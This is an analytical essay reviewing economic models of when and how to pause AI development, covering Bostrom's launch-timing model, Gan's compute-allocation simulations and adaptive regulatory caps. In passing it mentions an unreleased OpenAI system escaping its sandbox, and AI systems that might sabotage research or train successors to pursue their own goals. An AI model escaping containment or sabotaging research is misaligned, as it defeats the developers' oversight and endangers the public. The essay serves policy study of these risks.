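So far, the model has treated every year of safety research as equally productive. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can study a system that is ready to launch, so he divides the time before launch into phases with different rates of progress. Until such a system exists, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for one year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The first two of these phases remove almost half of the remaining risk in 16 months.

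| When the capability arrives | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

(The table gives the best pause after the capability arrives, in the scenarios with the 5 percent rate. "Initial risk" is the risk of a launch today.)

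The same values recur because 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years are the points at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. The length of the best pause therefore mostly reflects his guess about how long the burst lasts. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more.

Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the arrival of the capability. If it would normally take ten years and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to skip all ten years, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his schedule of safety progress, the extinction risk at launch under this plan is about 26 percent. If the capability arrived on its normal date and the same pause followed, the risk would be about 16 percent, but the launch would come ten years later.

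This advice also assumes that the finished system does no harm until somebody launches it. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, so a powerful system may be dangerous while its developers are still studying it. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous during the pause, for instance because less advanced AI helps people make biological weapons. If the capability already exists and the initial risk is 80 percent, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

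### How a pause could backfire

A planner in these models picks a date, but a real pause needs somebody to impose it. Bostrom lists ways that could go wrong. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. Research may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift research into military programmes, where outsiders have less oversight. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, and the authority that enforces it might become oppressive.

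He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent. He thinks the United States and China might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

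These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and most depend on the pause's design. One online critic replied that a pause might have been premature in 2023 but is unlikely to be in 2026. Bostrom also acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety research. His own preferred pause has a practical problem too, since his model often recommends pausing for 1.3 years and he says the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead.

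### The same sum for humanity

Bostrom cites an earlier model, published by D. Binder in 2021, that makes a similar calculation for humanity as a whole. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, threaten extinction at a yearly rate $m$ until an aligned superintelligence removes them. The launch carries a single risk $p(t)$, which falls as safety improves. In the terms used earlier, Binder weighs state risk against step risk. The chance of a good outcome is

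$$S(t)=e^{-mt}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

Delay helps as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger fraction each year than $m$. If the risk falls at a steady rate $r$, the best time to launch is when it reaches

$$p^*=\frac{m}{m+r}$$

This formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. If the extinction risk from other dangers is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, that takes around 38 years. Bostrom's planner launches after only 9.4 years, at a risk of 19 percent, because it aims to protect the people alive today rather than the survival of humanity.

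### Leaving out future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's choice of ethical view. He argues that by analysing only people alive today and leaving everyone else to future work, Bostrom can promote haste and then deny having recommended it. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might act on it.

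In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex ethics, whose parts philosophers can study separately. His earlier papers studied the impersonal view, which counts all possible future people, in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means that nobody should use the resulting dates as policy advice until the analysis includes the other parts.

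Many people alive today also care about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom's paper suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents'. Häggström answers that this covers only relatives who are already alive, and that he cares about future generations too. In response to similar criticism online, Bostrom said that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future.

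People may still give the future some weight, and even a small weight has a large effect. One of Bostrom's online critics tested the assumption that people would accept a 10 percent shorter life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, Bostrom's equations then allow a wait of almost 20 years instead of nine, which lowers the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent.

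The same critic also objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his simplest test, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, even though humanity would survive. Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That may explain why killing 97 percent for certain seems worse than a gamble with the same odds for everyone, but his models don't include this concern either.

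### Will people really live for centuries?

The case for hurrying depends on superintelligence greatly lengthening lives. If it would add only 20 years, and risk again falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years at an initial risk of 20 percent and about 20 years at 50 percent. If it would make lives much longer, the waits would be eight months and 9.4 years.

Critics also doubt that everyone would get the treatments. Suppose only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years to live. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, so a launch could pass the simple test even with a 77 percent chance of killing everyone, although nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit. Some critics add that a badly controlled superintelligence, or a small group in control of one, could make life worse than death, an outcome the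 models leave out.

Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, which would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which death rates fall to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy as soon as the capability exists. If it exists today and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, and so in effect gives it no chance in his main tables. In the online discussion, Bostrom wrote that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause late.

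### Who consents to the operation?

A heart patient normally decides whether to have surgery, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, whether or not they agreed. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he considers too strict, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He says Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and calls this omission a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

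Häggström also guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom notes that people can misunderstand their own interests. A planner who overrides their refusal for that reason is paternalistic, and in Häggström's view paternalism can't justify a large chance of killing the people it is supposed to help.

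A vote wouldn't settle the matter completely. If a majority chose to wait, some terminally ill people who wanted to take the risk would die without the chance, and if a majority chose to launch, people who voted against it might die as a result. But people who have time to wait can change their minds and vote again later, while nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone.

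## When does an extra month of safety research pay for the delay?

In Bostrom's model, the risk falls by a chosen percentage for each year of waiting. The coupling model shows how fast the risk must fall for a pause to be worthwhile, but not whether it will fall that fast. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what makes the risk fall. In Gan's model, an AI company has a limited number of chips, and its systems become safer only as fast as its safety research produces useful knowledge.

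### Three uses for the same chips

Gan's model starts when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. Computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so half the capability gain comes in the last three months.

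The hazard in month $t$ is

$$\lambda(t)=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the monthly state risk at capability $F$, $k(F)$ is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning, inspecting and testing AI systems. Each additional 0.69 units of $S$ halves both risks, for the present system and all later ones.

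Without any safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard over the whole period is

$$H=\int_0^1\frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF+\int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

Halving the speed doubles the first integral and leaves the second unchanged. In Gan's scenario, state risk and step risk are equal at full speed and together give a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, halving the speed would raise that chance to 87.5 percent.

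Slower progress lowers the risk only if $S$ grows enough in the extra time. In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of chips adds 0.086 units to $S$, which lowers every later hazard by 8.3 percent. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff also learn from systems already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of chips. Giving safety research all the chips, 20 times its usual share, therefore makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

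### The value of a month

Suppose the company pauses capability research at time $t$ and later resumes the same path. Let $m$ be the safety knowledge it gains per month of the pause, $A(t)$ the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w(t)$ the monthly hazard of standing still. A short pause lowers the cumulative hazard, per month, by

$$v(t)=m\,A(t)-w(t)$$

The pause lowers total risk if the knowledge gained removes more future hazard than the company adds by waiting. At the start of Gan's scenario, the future hazard is 1.386, and waiting adds 0.00235 a month. A month of research at the usual share cuts the future hazard by about 0.119, roughly 50 times what waiting adds.

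With a 12-month pause at the start, the new knowledge multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-12\times0.0861}$, or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The year of waiting adds only 0.018, because the first systems are not very dangerous and become safer during the pause. The total hazard is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, down from 75 percent without the pause.

The 40 percent is an input, so this is not evidence that a pause would achieve so much. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. The project gave them "for the sake of example" and stressed that it was highly uncertain. Its 40 percent describes a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Gan treats the figure as the result of a 12-month pause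 at the start, during which computing power stops growing, and works backwards to the productivity of safety research that would produce it. If the project had guessed 60 percent, the same method would give a productivity of 3.6 percent a month instead of 8.3.

Other estimates of the full-speed risk are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If every hazard shrinks in the same proportion, $A$ and $w$ shrink together, so a month that lowers the risk in the 75 percent scenario also lowers it in the others, though by less. The same 12-month pause reduces a 25 percent risk to 10 percent and a 5 percent risk to 1.9 percent.

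Gan's condition leaves out the benefits that a pause delays. In the coupling model, if AI doubles welfare and the discount rate is 2 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile at a 5 percent risk only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.9 percentage points. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk falls by 3.1 points. When the two models are combined, the delay is worthwhile if safety research is at least a little over a fifth as productive as he assumes. This comparison assumes that losing control of AI is as bad as everyone dying.

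### Early or late?

A month's pause helps less as development proceeds. With safety research at its usual share, a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. From month 15.9 on, a pause raises the cumulative hazard, because the current system is already dangerous and little future hazard is left for new safety knowledge to reduce. At full speed, the monthly hazard is only 0.0047 when development begins but reaches 1.20 by the time it finishes, and the last three months account for three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

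An early pause also depends less on safety research being productive. By the same formula, a short pause at the start lowers the risk even if safety research is only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. A short pause at month 15 lowers the risk only if safety research is at least about 60 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

The AI Futures Project argues for late delay instead, because it thinks time is most valuable near the end, when the risk of moving too quickly is higher and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Bostrom's schedule of safety progress rests on a similar idea. Gan's basic scenario assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive whatever systems the researchers can study. He therefore also tests cases of a 12-month pause in which productivity triples by the end of the period, and others in which half of the knowledge gained at the start no longer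 works on the final system.

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

(During this pause, safety research gets the chips that capability research normally uses and learns 2.16 times as fast, so the risk falls below 40 percent.)

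Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes apply, and even then by just 3 points. Losing early knowledge matters more, because it doubles the remaining risk no matter when the pause begins. However, the threefold rise in productivity is Gan's own choice, and a much steeper rise would strengthen the case for waiting.

The earliest possible pause in this model comes when AI can already do all of software engineering, so the results don't support pausing with much weaker systems. Amodei's doubts about a pause in 2023 concern that earlier stage.

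To choose between an early and a late pause, researchers would need to measure how much safety work lowers the assessed danger and how much of that protection still works on the next system. Counting papers or test scores wouldn't be enough. The flaws that OpenAI's agents found during its September pause are slight evidence for waiting, but those tests concerned security, and nobody reported whether weaker agents would have found the same flaws.

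### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project suggests four options and would start with the simplest.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced systems. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers. Companies could still prepare training data in advance and find ways to run existing systems more efficiently. The project presents this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

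Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its own systems would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But companies may keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which could make the research less relevant to their most advanced systems.

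Alternatively, companies could wait at least, say, nine months after training an AI system before using it in their own research. This would delay the moment when a system is capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to pursue its own goals. The public would also probably get new systems before companies used them to build the next ones.

The project would ideally limit risk itself, such as to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and a company could go faster whenever it could show that doing so was safe. The project admits that 1 percent is enormous. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a 1 percent monthly risk is about 14,000 times that per hour. The project also warns that companies would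 press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use these subjective estimates to punish companies it disliked.

Gan simulates all four options, with two versions of the pause. He adjusts each so that no milestone comes more than 12 months late. The table shows by how many percentage points each lowers the 75 percent risk. A negative number means the risk rises.

| Rule | Basic scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Productivity triples | Safety research improves with total computing power |
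|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 | 70.9 |
| Pause, freed chips go to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
| Pause, all chips serve customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Only older AI in research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 | 36.0 |
| Limit on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 | 73.7 |

In the basic scenario, a pause lowers the risk more than four times as much if the freed chips go to safety research instead of customers. A pause in which the chips go to customers, the project's simplest option, is therefore one of the weakest.

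The limit on risk, its preferred option, ranks anywhere from worst to best depending on the scenario. In the basic scenario it has no effect until month 13, when the hazard first reaches the limit. It then delays the company at the most dangerous stage, when little of the period remains for new safety knowledge to reduce risk. If safety research is weak, the company spends many months at or near the limit, and the total risk rises even though no single month exceeds it. If safety research improves enough as AI or computing power advances, a late delay becomes the most valuable kind. The choice between a risk limit and an early pause therefore depends largely on how much safety research gains from better AI and more chips. The simulations test only particular settings of each rule, so a better-designed risk limit might do better.

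### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government might want to promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the year stands for the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

The government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state risk alone would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Even with every chip devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$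 times as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

This minimum is generous, because it leaves no chips for building the final system. It doesn't depend on the full-speed risk being 75 percent, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion to that risk. But if the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the minimum would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21.

To keep both promises, Gan proposes that the company devote all its chips to safety research for a year and then "replay" normal development, following its original path exactly one year late. By then it has four times the computing power it would have had on the original schedule, so capability research needs only an eighth of the chips instead of half, and the rest go to safety research.

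The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. It leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a plan that works nor show that none exists.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, even though they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is this small only because services are far more valuable after development finishes, when the company has more chips and better AI. If normal development took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43 percent.

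A government that could be sure of the full assumed productivity could choose a plan that reduces customers' services by less. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then divide its chips between safety research (40 percent), customers (39 percent) and capability research (21 percent). Customers would lose about 4 percent of their services over five years, but about half of those in the first two years. The remaining risk would be 8 percent.

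Gan doesn't convert risk into services, but the two can be roughly compared. Losing 13 percent of AI services over five years is equivalent to losing about eight months of them. Suppose those services are worth as much as everything else in people's lives, and the full-speed risk is only 5 percent. The plan that gives up more services would lower that risk to about 0.3 percent, so it would be worthwhile if a catastrophe destroyed more than about 14 years of present welfare. Extinction would destroy more than that on almost any view, including one that counts only people alive today.

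The plan's weak point is its assumption that a year of research on the earliest system will protect people from much more capable ones. If half of the findings no longer apply to the later systems, the plan fails even at Gan's own estimate of how productive safety research is, because the research would need to be 1.07 times as productive.

### Who should give up the chips?

More safety research doesn't always require a delay, because it can use chips that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking chips from capability research. Diverting chips from customers keeps new capabilities on schedule, whereas diverting them from capability research slows progress. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow but makes customers wait longer for better AI.

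Suppose customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If all the extra chips for safety research come from the customers' share, safety research can have a constant 14.8 percent of computing power instead of 5 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the safety research early lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Safety research then starts with more than a third of the chips and is back to 5 percent about three months before the end. Customers lose less by giving up chips early, because there are fewer chips then and the AI that runs on them is less useful. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

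At this budget, letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. An estimate of a pause's benefit should therefore include only what the pause adds to safety research that causes no delay. Once early safety research has cut the risk to 51 percent, the remaining cumulative hazard is about 0.71 instead of 1.39, and the first month of a pause is worth about half as much as it would be without that research.

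Slowing capability research becomes more useful if customers can give up more of their services. When they lose 69 percent of their services during the period, safety research alone reduces the risk to 30 percent. Slowing capability research as well reduces it to 21 percent, with a maximum delay of less than three months. By then, customers have so few chips left that each one is very valuable to them.

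For small budgets, Gan finds that the better source of chips depends on what share of the company's chips customers could use after development finishes. If it is more than 63.5 percent, delaying the finish would hurt customers a lot, so it is better to take chips from them now. If it is less, some should come from capability research too.

This threshold varies a great deal with the assumptions. When capability research uses more than 64 percent of the chips, some should go to other uses, regardless of how many chips customers could use later. Gan cites financial accounts from Anthropic in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. He concludes that companies like Anthropic should take chips from capability research. But the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use, so capability research's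 share could be below 64 percent. The answer also depends on how quickly extra AI services lose value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

Some safety research may also make AI more capable. Gan tests what happens when a government has to fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. If safety research doesn't advance capability, a single set of shares leaves at most 0.15 points more risk than the best choice for each level of productivity, at the 11.5 percent budget. If it does, the difference can reach 5.9 points. A government that only sets shares therefore doesn't need to know exactly how productive safety research is, but one that promises a ceiling and a deadline does.

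## What is it worth to wait and learn how dangerous AI is?

In Gan's model, people use a pause to make AI safer. They could also use it to learn how dangerous AI already is before taking a step they can't reverse. Waiting would then give them information without reducing the danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI system is safe with a probability of 90 percent and dangerous with a probability of 10 percent. Adopting a safe system is worth 50 years of present welfare, adopting a dangerous one loses 200, and nobody can withdraw the system later. Adopting it at once has an expected value of

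$$0.9\times50-0.1\times200=25$$

Society could instead wait a year for a test that always distinguishes a safe system from a dangerous one. Suppose the delay reduces the value of a safe system from 50 to 49. Society then adopts the system only if it is safe, for an expected value of $0.9\times49$, or 44.1, and the benefit of the information far exceeds the loss from the delay.

A much less accurate test could still justify the wait. If it never flags a safe system as dangerous, it needs to detect only 4.5 percent of dangerous ones. But waiting is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. With these numbers, adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 20 percent. If the worst possible result would raise the estimate from 10 to 15 percent, society would adopt the system regardless, and the year would be wasted. Even a perfect test isn't worth a year's wait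 if the chance of danger is below about 0.5 percent.

Here, people benefit from waiting even though the system is as likely to be dangerous as before, because they can refuse to adopt it if they learn it is dangerous. In the coupling model, people went ahead after a temporary pause whatever they had learned, so the pause was worthwhile only if it made AI safer.

### Why a better technology can call for slower adoption

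In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this decision over decades and across a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, and they call this discovery a disaster. Sectors using the new technology when the disaster comes suffer damage in proportion to its quality, because a more capable system does more harm when misused. Some of those sectors can't switch back to the old technology.

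Before any disaster, sector $i$ should use the new technology if

$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

$Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their rates of improvement. The left side is the extra output from the new technology, where $\alpha$ measures how well it suits the work. On the right, $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if so, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is what such a sector would lose: the old technology's future output, plus the future damage $\delta_i Q_N$ beyond the new technology's output. $\rho$ is the discount rate.

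Society learns just from the passage of time, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that a disaster is coming, $\mu$, starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, $\mu$ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

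A one-year pause reveals very little at this speed. The chance that the disaster strikes during the year is about 1 percent, and if it doesn't, $\mu$ falls only from 20 to 19.2 percent.

Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in the new technology can make slower adoption optimal. Their example has a discount rate of 4 percent and an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, the best path reaches full adoption after a little over 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster improvement makes the damage grow faster in sectors that can't switch back. By the formula, future damage in those sectors adds up to about 71 times the first year's at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

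The result is less general than it sounds. Solving the same example year by year shows that adoption of the faster technology should begin after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because the faster technology overtakes the old one sooner. Its adoption falls behind that of the slower technology only after about 22 years. The factor of 500 also comes from setting growth almost equal to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent and nothing else changed, the faster technology reaches full adoption after about 24 years and the slower one after about 31, so the paradox disappears.

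The result also depends on how damage grows as the technology improves. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same is true if damage is proportional to the technology's quality but smaller than its output. They think large, proportional damage is a better assumption for AI. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but the model fits extinction badly because sectors that kept the old technology continue to operate after the disaster.

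Private firms adopt too fast because they follow the same rule but count only the damage they bear themselves. In one example, the damage would be four times the sector's output, and a firm bears only half of its share. Firms then reach full adoption after roughly 30 years with the slower technology and 40 with the faster one, over a decade too early in both cases.

Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so the sector that should wait longest might adopt it first. A tax on using AI could correct this if the government set a different rate for each sector. A single rate would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that the government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a disaster is low enough.

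### When waiting teaches nothing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn how dangerous a technology is at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the earlier model) questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He compares "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm before anyone adopts AI, with learning by doing, in which harm appears only once people use it. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it can hardly test how education changes once every student has one, because that depends on how students and teachers respond.

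His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to adopt AI. It may then learn that AI is harmful before choosing again in the second. With learning by doing, wider use makes society more likely to discover harm. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption, compared with a world where learning is impossible.

| | Harm shows only in use | Tests can reveal harm |
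|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw AI later | Adopt more, unless the risk is very high | No change |
| They can't, and AI looks worthwhile | Adopt less, unless the risk is very low | Adopt less, if the tests are good enough |
| They can't, and AI looks too risky | Adopt some, unless the risk is too high | No change |

Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4, and that the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. If nobody can learn whether AI is harmful, society should adopt it when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If people can learn this by using AI and can then withdraw it, society should adopt it fully even when the chance of harm is 38 percent. Society expects a loss in the first period, but it then knows whether to continue.

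If people can't withdraw AI once they adopt it, the chance to learn from using it is a reason to adopt it partially at first. At a risk of 20 percent, society should start with 69 percent of possible uses instead of all of them, because whatever it adopts now will keep doing damage if AI proves harmful. At 26 percent, it should start with 47 percent instead of none, because limited use may show that the rest is safe.

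Tests give a reason to wait only when people would otherwise adopt AI and couldn't withdraw it later. In that case, if the risk is 20 percent, society should wait when the tests have more than a 37 percent chance of exposing a harmful AI. If the tests have no chance of exposing one, society learns nothing by waiting and loses a period's benefits.

For this reason, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the research, bases the case for a pause on what can be learned during it. It also limits the argument to "non-existential risks". Gans's examples are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he says most fears of catastrophe are about future systems.

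The argument for learning from use fails if the first clear evidence of harm is an irreversible catastrophe, but it can still hold if smaller failures come first and people respond to them. Gans also suggests preparing ways to limit harm, such as better cybersecurity or a wider range of AI designs to switch to. Better protection makes early use less harmful, but it also reduces the value of learning because there is less harm to avoid.

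### A speed limit that moves with the news

A regulator may not know which kind of learning will matter, or how much a company has already learned in private. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both uncertainties in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than its share if the technology succeeds or bears less than its share of the harm if it fails, so it is more willing to take risks than society would be.

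They look for the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. For each possible rule, such as a tax or a cap, they find the firm whose private knowledge and interests would make the result worst for society, and then they choose the rule whose worst result is least bad. "Worst case" refers only to the firm. The regulator still assigns a probability to the technology being dangerous and averages over good and bad outcomes. The guarantee therefore protects society from a firm that knows or wants something unexpected, but not from a regulator who badly underestimates the danger.

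The best rule by this standard is a cap. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The cap can rise as the regulator learns, and the firm may stay below it without penalty.

No rule can guarantee more than this, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and the regulator could then do no better by running the technology itself. The cap does guarantee this much, because a firm that likes to gamble will go slower than the law allows only if it has bad news or expects it might get some, and society then gains from its caution too. The full proof is much longer because the firm may slow down only to keep its options open.

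A fixed pause ends on a set date, regardless of what people have learned. In the example at the start, suppose a firm ignores the danger and adopts the system as soon as it is allowed to. A one-year pause then has an expected value of $0.9\times49-0.1\times200$, or 24.1, which is slightly worse than no pause, even though the test has shown by then whether the system is safe. An adaptive limit also forbids adoption during the year, but afterwards it allows only a system that passed the test, which raises the expected value to 44.1. An adaptive limit can therefore include a pause, but that pause ends only when the evidence of safety is good enough.

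The regulator must also want to keep its promise. If it might replace the rule later, a firm could change its behaviour now to get easier rules in future. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a cap that adapts to the regulator's knowledge gives a similar guarantee when people learn only by developing the technology further. They say the newer result also holds if people can make the technology safer while they wait.

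How high the cap should be depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger and on how fast it expects to learn, so these proofs don't specify a level. The model also has only one firm, whose progress the regulator can always see.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" was premature, because stronger systems had since done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before the sandbox escape that led OpenAI to pause training. Under an adaptive limit, such an event should lower the planned cap.

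### Delaying use or delaying research

Acemoglu and Lensman model the adoption of a new technology that improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so society can put off using it for decades while learning about its risks, without losing any progress. A pause in research would also stop the improvement. At 3.8 percent growth, a one-year research pause leaves the technology's quality about 3.7 percent lower in every later year, which reduces its output and any damage in the same proportion. A one-year delay in using it loses only that year's extra output.

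People also learn about different systems in the two cases. A company that delays the use of a finished system can test the system it is about to release. If it pauses research instead, the next system doesn't exist yet, so tests of today's systems help only if the results carry over to the next one. But delaying use doesn't protect against a system that causes harm before its release, as OpenAI's might have done.

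Gans's model is also about adoption, but readers have applied it to research. The *Economic Policy* summary concludes that slowing "AI research and implementation" makes no sense when only real use reveals the harms. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper commentary, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. The model doesn't include research, so it can't directly support the point about research. Learning how AI affects employment may take millions of users, but a company can test whether a system tries to escape without giving anyone outside the company access to it.

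A version of his argument does apply to research if we replace adoption with training a new system. If researchers can learn about a danger only by building a system that might have it, pausing training delays both the system and what they would learn from it. Small experiments are then worthwhile as long as a failure stays small.

Koh and Sanguanmoo intend their model to cover technology that firms either deploy or develop, but some of its assumptions fit deployment better. In the model, a higher level of technology brings its benefits or harms at once, whereas an unreleased system earns little from customers. The assumption of irreversibility also fits development less well, because a company can delete a system it has trained but not released, though its staff will still know how to build another.

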